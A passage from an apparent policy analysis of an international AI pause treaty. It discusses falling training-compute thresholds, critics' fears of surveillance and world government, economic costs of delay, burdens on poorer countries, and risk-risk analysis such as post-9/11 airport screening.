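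A newer estimate from Epoch AI is higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores on 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability equals k log F + b, where F is its training computation, k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and found an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the training computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

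Ho and colleagues give a wide range, from 1 to 50, mostly because k is hard to estimate. Two of the Llama families imply values of g around 4 and 5, while the third, which the researchers trust least, implies 20. When they included only models that used the most efficient methods of their time, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40. They also assumed that g is the same for small and large training runs.

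MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation so far. This is close to the measure treaty designers need, since anyone violating a treaty will use the most efficient method available. On this measure, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 60 a year on a weighted average, with a median of 16. But a model trained with little computation can learn from the output of one trained with much more, so these rates may overstate progress under a halt, when nobody would be training better models to learn from.

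| g | Computation after five years | Chips for a three-month run | Rent at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 10²⁶ | 25,000 | $111 million |
| 3 (older estimates) | 4 × 10²³ | About 100 | $460,000 |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues) | 1.3 × 10²² | About 3 | $14,000 |
| 9 (Ho and colleagues, most efficient methods) | 1.7 × 10²¹ | One chip for 39 days | $1,900 |
| 16 (MIRI, median) | 10²⁰ | One chip for 2 days | $110 |
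| 60 (MIRI, weighted average) | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | One chip for 4 minutes | 14 cents |

The last row is absurd, which is a good reason not to project any of these rates very far. The difference between rates of 3 and 6 is small compared with the researchers' margins of error, but after five years it is the difference between needing a room full of equipment and needing a single workstation. The table is also too reassuring, because someone who can wait a year instead of three months needs only a quarter as many chips, and chips keep getting faster.

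The number of places to inspect grows as the threshold falls. If the world had 10 million such chips, their owners could form at most 400 clusters of 25,000 chips, about 95,000 clusters of 105, or 3 million of the size that g = 6 implies. If inspecting each site cost $100,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the annual totals would be $40 million, $9.5 billion and $300 billion. The largest total is less than 0.3% of world output, and giving inspectors access to 3 million premises would be a bigger problem than the money.

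There is evidence that the threshold would fall more slowly as it got lower. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By testing the main innovations on small models and adding estimates from other research, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest seems to come from methods that help more as training runs get bigger. For example, the transformer design used in modern language models needed 7.9 times less computation than its predecessor to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with a method that doubles efficiency in a tiny run and multiplies it by 1,000 in a huge one.

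A hundredfold gain over 11 years is a factor of about 1.5 a year. Suppose g is 6 until the threshold reaches 10²⁴ operations and 1.5 after that. The run would take about 95 chips after five years instead of 3. Gundlach and colleagues experimented on models far smaller than any treaty would cover, so nobody knows where the slowdown would begin, or whether it would apply to the newer methods behind recent progress.

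Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that most of the gain may come from better training data. If so, a ban on algorithms research would miss the main cause, and a treaty meant to slow g would also have to restrict data preparation.

Governments could also leave the threshold where it is. Frontier capabilities have been rising by about 0.55 points a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, and they estimate that better methods would still add about 0.3 points a year if training computation stopped growing. A fixed cap would therefore roughly halve the speed of progress. This treaty would be much cheaper to enforce, but it would not bring the halt that MIRI wants.

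### Whether a lasting pause would need a police state

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett (not Peter Barnett of MIRI) argued that an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state. He meant a pause with no fixed end date that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years, and he put the chance of one at 10% to 50%. He thought training an AI as capable as a human might eventually take only about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. Any country that broke the pause could become immensely rich, so he expected that maintaining it for more than a few decades would require constant worldwide surveillance. He called this conclusion uncertain.

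The calculation supports his premise that training will become cheap. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about four years at g = 3, and in under three years at g = 6. His conclusion about a police state depends on how far the computation needed for training keeps falling. A hundred advanced chips cost millions of dollars and need special power and cooling, and governments could license them much as they license explosives. Three chips fit in one machine under a desk, and police would need something like their powers against drugs to find them. Those powers haven't stopped drug smuggling.

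The rate g also depends partly on the treaty. If limits on research meant that each year brought only half a year's progress, a g of 6 would fall to about 2.4, and the run would take about 290 chips after five years instead of 3. Governments can therefore either monitor researchers closely or search widely for chips. Barnett is right that a pause that does neither will fail within a few years if g is high. But monitoring researchers would intrude seriously on thousands of specialists, not on the whole population, so it would not be a global police state.

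In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, a September 2026 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year, with a range of 3 to 30. More and more organisations can therefore afford powerful AI, and a regulator that wants to keep controlling AI of a given power has to cover all of them. Hanson also sees no natural line between AI and other software, and expects an AI agency to expand until it covers most software and hardware, which would in effect require a world government.

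Hanson's tenfold figure measures the fall in the price of an answer, which is different from g. That price includes the cost of running a trained model, and it falls when chips get cheaper or companies compete harder, as well as when methods improve. His figure would be the right one for a treaty that controlled who may use powerful AI. For a limit on training, the estimates of g are the relevant ones, and most are lower. His point about ordinary hardware still holds at the lower end of the table, since a few dozen gaming cards could do the work of three advanced chips.

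He disagrees with treaty advocates partly about the benefits. In a reply to a reader on Overcoming Bias, he said that AI is unlikely to kill all humans soon, and that he would highly value a successful AI civilisation even without people in it. For someone who shares those views, even small costs would be enough to reject a treaty, while someone who puts the risk at 10% could accept his whole argument about expanding scope and still want one.

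The Internet Governance Project (IGP), a research group that Milton Mueller helped found, published a critique in June 2026 after Anthropic called for the option of a global pause. IGP argues that a moratorium would need the cooperation of every government and every firm in the computer industry. It says the United States, China, Russia, India and others would not trust one another enough to cooperate or open their best software and hardware to foreign inspectors, and that nobody could force a large state to comply. IGP adds that a pause that worked would mean systematic surveillance of computing worldwide.

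IGP's claim about every firm is too strong for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which only a few very rich companies can reach. The claim becomes more accurate each year the threshold falls. The objection about large states is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the arithmetic.

There are good replies to all three critics. Governments have held back several technologies without becoming police states. Many countries ban human cloning, and nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. A Chinese court jailed the scientist He Jiankui in 2019 for creating gene-edited babies. But cloning promises little profit, whereas AI could make a country much richer. The Soviet Union also signed the treaty banning biological weapons and kept making them in secret.

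Hanson objects to another part of the plan in *This Time Is Always Different*. He says he knows of no committee that had the power to block a change until it judged the change good, and then allowed it. Recombinant DNA research is at least a partial counterexample. Biologists paused some experiments in 1974, met the next year to agree on precautions, and resumed under official guidelines in 1976. But that pause was voluntary and short, and nobody was making money from the work yet. Germany's three-month halt to its older reactors in 2011, which turned into a complete exit from nuclear power, fits Hanson's account better. Katja Grace, who researches AI forecasts, thinks the danger of never restarting AI development is low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026).

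Defences may improve as well. One of Hanson's readers suggested that regulators' tools would get better along with the technology. If licensed companies stayed two years ahead of anything a secret laboratory could train, they could use their models to repair software and detect attacks before the laboratory caught up. This works only if licensed development continues, because a complete halt would leave defenders with today's models while hidden ones slowly improved.

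The dangerous level may also change. A model that could break into most banks today might be harmless in five years if the banks have fixed their software, in which case the threshold wouldn't have to fall with g. But some dangers don't fade with time. A recipe for a new disease would still be deadly if hospitals had no vaccine. Hanson considers a rule that covers only the most powerful systems at any given time, and argues that if it held those systems back, it would still cover more and more people as they caught up. He is probably right about a long halt, but under a mild slowdown the leaders would keep pulling ahead of the rest.

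### Benefits delayed or lost

Estimates of what AI will add to the economy vary widely. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise annual world output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years. Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), expected a gain of about 1% of American output over the same period.

Either figure gives a rough cost of delay. If output rises in ten equal yearly steps of 0.7% and then stays at the higher level, a treaty that delays every step by a year leaves output one step lower in each of ten years, a total loss of 7% of one year's output. A year's delay would therefore cost about $7 trillion on Goldman's estimate, and about $1 trillion if the whole world gained what Acemoglu expects for the United States.

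The same method applies to shorter delays. According to IGP, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process that gives officials up to 30 days to review a new model before its release to other partners, down from 90 days in an earlier version. If such a review delayed every model in the world, shortening it by 60 days would be worth about $1.2 trillion using Goldman's figure and $0.2 trillion using Acemoglu's. The true value is lower, because companies can do much of their other preparation during a review.

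These figures hold only if a treaty would stop all the gains, but a halt on stronger models would leave today's models in use. The careers charity 80,000 Hours makes this point in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, where its presenter says people have "barely scratched the surface" of what current models can do. If existing models could deliver three-quarters of the expected gain, a one-year delay would cost about $1.8 trillion on Goldman's figure instead of $7 trillion.

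Current gains from AI may also be smaller than they look. The Week's *Can we really put the brakes on AI development?* relays a column by John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times about a study of American software developers. After adopting AI tools, the developers created or edited 300% more files but released only 30% more software, because people still had to check the work. Counting files instead of released software would therefore overstate the benefit lost in a pause tenfold.

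The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain this gap in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did, because firms have to reorganise their work before they gain much. On that view, a short pause in developing new models would cost little, since firms would still be learning to use the existing ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless oppose non-proliferation, or policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think the knowledge is already too widespread for such policies to work without drastic enforcement. They also argue that relying on a few models creates single points of failure, because a flaw in one would affect every product built on it. They would rather make society more resilient by strengthening defences against misuse of any model. Their argument is strongest for attacks that defenders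 can absorb, such as fraud or ordinary hacking. It is weaker for a system that no defence could stop, which they consider much less likely than MIRI does.

Economic models of this kind leave out the largest claimed benefit, a much longer life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom considers only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If developing it had a probability p of killing everyone, their life expectancy would be (1 − p) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 as long as p is below about 97%.

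Delay can still be better than haste, because it can make the gamble safer. Almost 0.8% of the world's people die each year. If superintelligence has an 80% chance of going well, a year's delay lowers existing people's chance of reaching the long life by about 0.6 percentage points (0.8% of 80%). On this simplified version of Bostrom's reasoning, delay is worthwhile whenever a year of safety work raises the chance of success by more than that. Early safety work might easily do so, but later work would help less as the easy problems ran out. Bostrom finds that in many cases the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

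The result depends on counting only existing people. Anyone who also values the future generations that extinction would prevent will accept a much longer delay for a much smaller gain in safety. The result also depends on whether superintelligence would deliver such long lives, on which there is no evidence either way, and on how much ordinary medicine would achieve in the meantime. But it shows that forgone benefits can be as large as the harms a treaty is meant to prevent, at least for people who are old or ill now.

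### Which countries would pay

A strict treaty would reduce the lead in AI that the United States and China hold, along with their companies' profits, but the two governments would write most of the rules, and other countries would have less influence. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, report that Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine-learning and large language models, and only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

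Iluobe and Selvan warn of "governance dependency", in which African countries live under rules that others wrote for different conditions. For example, safety tests designed abroad don't work reliably in places with different languages, weaker infrastructure and fewer regulators. They read 35 official speeches and statements, along with the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union. Every strategy stressed development, and very few discussed long-term dangers such as the concentration of power.

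This study supports strong rules, though its findings could easily be used against them. It calls the trade-off between safety and innovation largely artificial and urges African governments to take a bigger part in writing the rules. Because it measured what governments say in public, it can't show how much foreign rules would cost African economies. It does show which governments are missing when others decide which costs to count.

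Gupta and Reddie are more critical of the rules themselves. They argue that computation thresholds ration access by wealth, because large companies can afford reporting and secure facilities while small laboratories often can't. The US government's January 2025 plan for AI chip exports gave many countries a fixed quota of computing power, regardless of how they intended to use it. The Commerce Department announced within four months that it would withdraw the plan. Gupta and Reddie say such policies push poorer countries into renting AI from richer ones. The same rules don't cover small systems that can do harm, such as the targeting models with only a few million parameters that Ukraine's army runs on modest hardware.

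A threshold of 10²⁶ operations costs African laboratories almost nothing directly, since none of them is close to it. The burden would come as the threshold was lowered. If the cost of a given training run falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3), a run that costs $111 million today would cost about $460,000 in five years. A university in Nairobi might then be able to afford it, at about the time the lower threshold began to forbid such runs or require a licence for them.

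Compliance costs would make this worse. If the audit and security measures for a licence cost $5 million (an invented figure), they would add less than 5% to the cost of a $111 million run, which fits Belfield's claim that compliance would take a small fraction of development costs. But they would cost about 11 times as much as a $460,000 run. Belfield's plan to raise the threshold over time would avoid this problem, but the capability it originally covered would no longer be controlled.

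Poorer countries would also gain from a treaty, because they are least able to protect themselves from an AI disaster that starts elsewhere. Drafters could compensate them for the treaty's restrictions with guaranteed access to approved models, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised civilian nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. They would have to back that promise with a budget and a procedure, or it could go largely unmet, as the drug convention's promise of morphine has in many poorer countries.

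## Concentrated power and lock-in

No global institution has ever been strong enough to stop a major power from building a technology it wanted, so there is no record of how often such institutions turn against the people they govern. By contrast, economists can count how often pollution rules cost more than forecast. The available evidence consists of arguments, partial precedents, and the judgement of experts who have never seen such an institution. This evidence is weak, even though the harm could be larger than all the other harms of strong AI governance combined.

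The critics' argument has four premises:

- Controlling AI everywhere requires concentrated capacity to detect, decide and enforce.
- That capacity outlives the purpose for which governments created it.
- A global holder of the capacity has no outside rival, and nobody can leave its territory.
- AI makes surveillance and enforcement cheap, so the holder needs few willing helpers.

If all four are true, misrule could last for centuries once it began. Critics must also assume that someone will eventually abuse the power, which is easy to believe given history. The argument depends on every premise, so it largely fails against a treaty that makes any one of them false.

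### An old debate about world government

Around 1310 Dante argued that a universal monarch would end war, because a ruler who already owned everything would have nothing left to want. Hobbes defended absolute power inside states but thought a world sovereign unnecessary. He expected disorder between states to cause less misery than disorder between individuals, because states protect their subjects' work.

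The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kant as fearing both an all-powerful and a powerless world government. Kant thought a universal monarchy would be a despotism, but he expected it to collapse into anarchy eventually because laws lose force as a government's range grows. Since a government that collapses can't lock anything in, the modern fear of permanent misrule depends on technology overcoming the distance that Kant thought would defeat a world monarch.

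The atomic bomb revived the idea of a world government. In 1946 Einstein called for one with sole control of offensive weapons. Responding to such hopes, the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued that humanity lacked the social bonds to support a world government, so it would have to rule by authoritarian means. In 1979 the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz added that a world government would pursue its own organisational interests, as national governments do.

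Others have looked for ways to govern without a central ruler. Anne-Marie Slaughter, an international lawyer, favours networks in which national regulators, judges and legislators work directly with their foreign counterparts. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist, would require several separate authorities to agree before anyone could use the most destructive weapons.

If Deudney is right, strong control does not require concentrated capacity. An AI treaty could let one body keep the register of chips, require a second to approve inspections, and leave penalties to member states. The nuclear and drug regimes already separate inspection from punishment. Dividing powers causes delay, however, and a state with a veto can protect itself. The division also works best when inspectors watch only a few dozen data centres. If cheaper training forced them to search ordinary offices, national police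 would have to do most of the work, and the treaty would give despots a respectable justification for those searches.

### Whether powers outlast their purpose

Ilya Somin, a law professor writing for the Cato Institute, points to the United States, Canada and Australia, where central power has tended to grow despite constitutional limits, especially in crises. But those governments had armies and the power to tax, so international organisations are a closer comparison for an AI governance body.

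Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) classified about 52% of international economic organisations as functioning, about 10% as dead, and about 38% as "zombies" that still operated but made little progress towards their goals. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2020) covered all kinds of intergovernmental organisation founded since 1815 and found that more than a third had died. She later found that new, small and loosely organised bodies were the most likely to close. A global AI agency would have many members and a permanent staff, so it would probably last longer than most.

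We can learn little about an organisation's powers from whether it survives. The Bank for International Settlements opened in 1930 to handle German reparations, which more or less ended two years later. The 1944 Bretton Woods conference recommended closing it, but it took on new work helping central banks cooperate and has done little obvious harm. The European Coal and Steel Community closed on schedule in 2002, when its 50-year founding treaty expired, but the expiry date did not end its functions, which passed to the European Union.

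Governments have closed at least one powerful inspectorate. The UN commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons had unusually wide powers of access. Its inspectors left in March 2003, but the Security Council did not close it until June 2007, even though it had nothing left to inspect. Governments might be slower to give up a chip register that other departments had begun to use.

Somin warns that strong global governance could become a world state in all but name, and that voters would be less alert to it without the label. The best evidence for his view is the European Union, which grew from a market in coal and steel into a union with a common currency and a court whose rulings bind governments. Yet its members agreed to the main steps by treaty, and Britain left in 2020. The Universal Postal Union has coordinated mail since 1874 without gaining an army or the power to tax. An agency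 seems more likely to expand when its subject affects many other areas, so expansion seems a greater risk with AI than with mail.

### Why totalitarian states ended

The economist Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib (2005) whether totalitarian states were short-lived by nature or by luck. Nazi Germany lost a war, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own citizens after Stalin and collapsed in 1991, and China changed course after Mao. Caplan thinks the weak point is succession. A regime that must keep up with freer rivals has to let its future leaders learn from the outside world, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals, so it could shield its future leaders from ideas that might weaken that faith.

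In the chapter that followed, *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 25% if a world government of any kind emerged, and at 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall. The first two guesses together imply a 20% chance that a world government emerges (5% divided by 25%). These are one economist's intuitions, but they show that his worry depends heavily on the loss of rival countries.

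Three regimes are a small sample, and others fit Caplan's account less well. North Korea's ruling family has passed power down twice despite having a rich, free neighbour for decades. Outside rivals don't guarantee an end to tyranny, and a regime can solve the succession problem without ruling the world. Tokugawa Japan fits better. Its rulers banned their subjects from going abroad in the 1630s and kept most foreigners out, and the regime lasted until 1868, 15 years after American warships arrived. But it wasn't totalitarian, and it also had domestic enemies.

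An AI inspectorate would differ from these governments because its member states would be independent and often hostile to one another. For Caplan's argument to apply, one state or faction would first have to capture the agency and use it to disarm the rest. That risk is greatest if the agency controls the only frontier models, and much smaller if it only inspects models that others control.

### Losing the exit

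Somin's objection to world government starts from his support for open borders. One vote almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to study policy, but people choosing a country to live in have good reason to learn about their options because their choice will certainly matter. Under a bad world government, people would have nowhere else to go. He concedes that a world state might remove the barriers that now keep most people from moving, but he doesn't trust it to.

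Somin also argues that small yearly risks add up. In his example, a democratic world government has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, which gives it about a 63% chance of doing so within a century. Somin puts the figure at 37%, but that is the chance that democracy survives all 100 years (0.99¹⁰⁰), so he understates the risk.

The calculation also leaves out recovery. Suppose a democracy has a 1% chance of failing each year, and a dictatorship has a 5% chance of ending. In the long run, the world would spend 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%, of its years under dictatorship. If a lack of rivals and ways to leave cut the chance of recovery to 0.1% a year, the share would rise to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. These figures are invented, but they show that a small risk of misrule can be tolerable if people can undo it and disastrous if they can't. Critics and defenders of global institutions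 would do better to argue about the chance of recovery than about the chance of failure.

A developer who disliked an AI treaty's rules would find the same ones in every country, since havens would defeat the treaty's purpose. People could still move abroad for other reasons, such as to escape poverty. Governments could still withdraw, as the United States did from the World Health Organization in January 2026, or break the rules. Canada legalised cannabis in 2018 despite the drug convention, and other governments did nothing serious about it. This freedom protects people from a bad regime, but it also lets a government leave to race ahead on AI. A longer notice period would make both kinds of departure harder.

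### Surveillance without willing helpers

Dictators have always needed soldiers, clerks and informers, any of whom might refuse an order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on citizens' work and cooperation, and that AI could remove that dependence. In the earlier illustration of Bostrom's surveillance scheme, officers watching screens took up three-fifths of the $140 budget. Software that did their job would cut the cost and remove the people most likely to object.

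In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. Whatever its mission, it would first have to stay in power, so it would crush dissent and look for scapegoats. It would also hold back harmless technologies, because new industries create new elites who demand influence, as merchants did in feudal Europe. It would need advanced AI and probably nuclear weapons, and would have good reason to develop the technologies it banned for everyone else.

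Tabarrok supports this with examples of mass killings by states, including the Mongol conquests, which may have killed over 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge, who killed nearly a fifth of Cambodians. These examples are strong evidence that powerful rulers can be murderous, but weaker evidence about global institutions, because these rulers had foreign rivals and killed anyway. Tabarrok accepts a more moderate form of global policing, and cites nuclear weapons as a technology that agreements and monitoring have restrained. He objects to the universal tags and cameras, and his objection applies to an inspection agency only if the agency grows into a similar system.

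National governments and large companies can buy the same cheap surveillance software as a global regime, with or without a treaty. The extra danger of a global regime is that it might pool information that governments now keep from one another.

### Many AI systems instead of one controller

Tabarrok thinks the safest response to Bostrom's urn of inventions is often to draw faster and with more hands, assuming every deadly invention has an antidote in the urn. Suppose the urn holds ten inventions, including one danger and its antidote. If people draw one at a time, the danger comes before the antidote 50% of the time. If they draw five at a time, the two arrive together 44% of the time, and the danger comes first only 28% of the time.

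This advantage nearly disappears in a large urn. With 1,000 inventions drawn ten at a time, the danger still comes before its antidote 49.5% of the time. The model also assumes that an antidote works as soon as somebody finds it, whereas a vaccine needs factories and months of production. Faster progress could still help by shortening the wait for an antidote, as Tabarrok says, but only if people survive until it arrives.

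The technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Plural AI*, makes a more practical case for many competing systems. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and considers concentrated power the greatest risk from AI. He thinks AI resembles the printing press more than the atomic bomb. He quotes a 1501 decree in which Pope Alexander VI said the Church must control the presses because they could spread evils as well as useful books. Luther's followers later used the presses to break the Church's monopoly.

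Naam argues that wide access lets defenders find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. He says that having several competing companies with closed models is already much safer than having one, and that open models that anyone can run reduce the chance of monopoly further. He would also like developers to use one another's AIs as checks. He admits that attacks on software will probably get worse before defenders catch up.

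Naam's case is strongest for software, where a defender can install a fix in minutes, and weaker for an engineered virus. Cross-checking also fails if all the models learned from similar data and share the same blind spot, as with the research teams that shared a wrong assumption. Naam told his interviewers he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose "a material extinction risk". Advocates of a treaty mostly believe that already, so the dispute is largely about how dangerous a single model can be, and agreeing about the dangers of monopoly would not settle it.

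### Power without international rules

Without a treaty, a single company or government might end up controlling the most capable AI, and it would answer to even fewer people than a global agency would. A weak agency might therefore protect pluralism better than no agency, if its inspectors could stop a laboratory from secretly gaining a large lead.

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, written for the research group Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson (2024) compared merging Western countries' efforts to build AI as capable as people into one project with keeping several. A merger would end the race among Western laboratories, but it might alarm China and speed up the race between countries. A single project could have better security, but it would also attract more determined spies. They judged the net effects on racing and security unclear.

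Their view on power was firmer. A single project would face fewer competitors able to notice or resist abuse, and it would probably be closely tied to one government. For this reason they guessed, without much confidence, that merging would do more harm than good. They advised working to make either arrangement safer instead of pushing for a merger.

This counts against proposals such as Belfield's allied project, which would put frontier training in the hands of one body. It applies much less to an agency that inspects several competing developers, because inspection leaves them in place. A ban on frontier training, such as MIRI's, would create no such project, though the officials who decide when to lift the ban would hold great power. Proposals for "international control" differ so much in how they concentrate power that a general warning about centralisation can mislead.

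### Could a world system end great-power war?

The most ambitious argument for global institutions is that they could make civilisation last. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk stayed at one in six every century, the chance of such a disaster within a thousand years would be 84%. Humanity can expect a long future only if the risk falls and stays low, and Jebari and Adler think a world system of governance could bring that about.

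They expect such a system to help in three ways. It would make war between great powers less likely, and they think only those states could fight a war large enough to threaten extinction. It would reduce the rivalry that leads governments to take reckless risks in peacetime. The Soviet Union, for example, could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and accidentally released anthrax in 1979. It would also help governments cooperate, for instance by ending the hoarding of medical supplies that worsened the Covid-19 pandemic.

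Jebari and Adler's world system could be a world state, but it could also be a union of sovereign countries so closely connected that war between them is practically impossible, as in the European Union. They also draw on the political scientist Alexander Wendt, who predicts a world state within about 200 years because people and nations will keep struggling until a common authority guarantees them recognition. If Wendt is right, a treaty would affect only when and how the world unites, and critics should worry most about the world state's constitution.

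Part of Jebari and Adler's conclusion is true by definition, because they define a world system as one that significantly reduces the risk of war between states. Whether real institutions would meet that definition is an open question, and they rely on theorists' predictions to answer it, including Francis Fukuyama's 1992 claim that liberal democracy had won. War could also continue inside a unified world. Tabarrok notes that some of the deadliest wars, including the American Civil War, took place within states.

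The other problem with Jebari and Adler's argument is lock-in. The argument depends on the system lasting a very long time, because a peace that fell apart after a century would not lower the long-run risk much. But the features that would make the system last, such as the absence of outside challengers, are the ones Caplan and Somin fear, and tyranny is not among the four objections that Jebari and Adler answer. A union of states might keep the peace while leaving people somewhere to go, but it would be easier to break up than a world state.

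Somin argues that a handful of major powers can solve most global problems by agreement, citing the Montreal Protocol. This approach would bring some of the same benefits with much less centralization. Jebari and Adler's focus on great powers partly supports him, because an arrangement among those few states would cover the wars Jebari and Adler fear most, though it would also leave those states in charge of everyone else.

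### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) quantified some of these fears in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. They recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

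Each expert rated only the AI risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming nobody adds safeguards for AI, and again assuming governments and organisations take "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps.

| Risk | What the experts read | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With pragmatic steps |
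|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | AI concentrates power and resources in certain groups, especially owners of powerful systems | 18.0% (range 12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | Developers or states race, and release unsafe systems | 16.6% (range 12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| Governance failure | Rules and oversight fail to keep pace with AI | About 14% | At least 5% |

The figure for governance failure is inferred. Saeri and colleagues give a single range of 14% to 17% for both governance failure and competitive dynamics, with competitive dynamics at 17%.

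None of these questions was about a global agency abusing its power. The experts were mostly considering powerful AI owners and slow regulators, so their answers describe the baseline and, if anything, support stronger governance. Their estimates for power centralisation did fall less than those for competitive dynamics when they imagined safeguards, and one expert explained that the companies developing AI are best placed to capture its benefits. But "pragmatic steps" could mean anything from an audit to an antitrust case, and nobody asked the experts whether an international inspectorate would reduce or increase concentration.

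The scale makes the 18% hard to interpret. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or led to worldwide "authoritarian lock-in". A loss of $100 billion is about 0.1% of a year's world output. One expert defended a high rating for power centralisation by citing ten large companies' share of the American stock market, while another worried about start-ups going bankrupt. The researchers acknowledge that experts may have pictured different harms. The 18% therefore can't be read as the probability of lasting tyranny, which is presumably much lower.

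The choice of experts may also push the figures up. People who study a risk tend to take it seriously, and some panel members nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records do. In earlier tournaments, forecasters put AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though they were judging events that would kill about 800 million people. The published ranges cover how much the averages might vary with a different draw of similar experts, but not how far all such experts might be wrong. There are no past cases of AI-enabled lock-in to check their estimates against.

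## Methods for finding costs and benefits that nobody has listed

The experts on the Delphi panel rated risks from the researchers' list, so the exercise couldn't measure any risk missing from it. Several methods aim to make such lists longer. Most take no more than a week to try, but the evidence that they work ranges from decent to almost nonexistent.

### Risk-risk analysis

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out the usual procedure in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995). The analyst names the risk that a measure is meant to reduce, then looks for risks the measure itself would create. For each new risk, the analyst asks whether it is the same kind of harm as the original and whether it falls on the same people. The last steps are to compare the risks by size, likelihood and timing, and to look for a different measure that would reduce all of them.

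American airport security is a good example. In November 2001, two months after the 9/11 attacks, Congress ordered airports to screen every checked bag for explosives by the end of 2002. Before the attacks they had screened about 5% of bags. The target risk was a bomb on an airliner, and the procedure gives four boxes to fill:

| | Air travellers | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Death while travelling | Travellers who drive instead and die in a crash | Other road users who die in those crashes |
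| Other harm | Longer waits, stolen or damaged luggage | Airlines lose revenue |

Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel*, measured how many travellers gave up flying. Airports began screening on different dates, so they could compare airports that had started with airports that hadn't. Screening cut the number of passengers starting a journey by about 6%, and by 9% at the 50 busiest airports. On trips of under 500 miles from those airports, where driving is a realistic alternative, the drop was about 16%. The number of connecting passengers, who take the same flights but don't go through security again, didn't change, and neither fares nor flight schedules explained the drop.

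From this they estimated, very roughly, that the airlines lost $1.1 billion and that more than 100 people died on the roads. The security technologist Bruce Schneier later quoted an essay that cited the same economists but put the toll at 500 or more a year (Schneier (2013), in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*). The economists' summary doesn't give the period their count covers, so part of the gap may come from counting a few months instead of a year.

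These deaths are easy to confuse with the road deaths that *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) attributed to travellers' reaction to the attacks. It estimated 327 such deaths a month in late 2001, and as many as 2,300 in total. Most bag screening hadn't started by then, so counting those deaths as an effect of the security rules would overstate the harm the rules caused.

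If airport screening causes 100 road deaths a year, it has to stop one bombing of a 200-seat airliner every two years to prevent as many deaths as it causes. At 500 road deaths a year, it would have to stop five every two years. Both risks could be reduced by screening bags behind the check-in desk, which added no time for passengers. Seven airports had installed machines there by the end of 2003.

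The same four boxes can hold benefits, which analysts often forget to list. *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (Rascoff and Revesz, 2002) argues that people who look for the side effects of regulation mostly look for harmful ones. The side benefits can be larger than the intended benefit. When the EPA limited mercury from power stations in 2011, the mercury benefits it could price came to no more than $6 million a year, while the accompanying reduction in fine soot was worth tens of billions.

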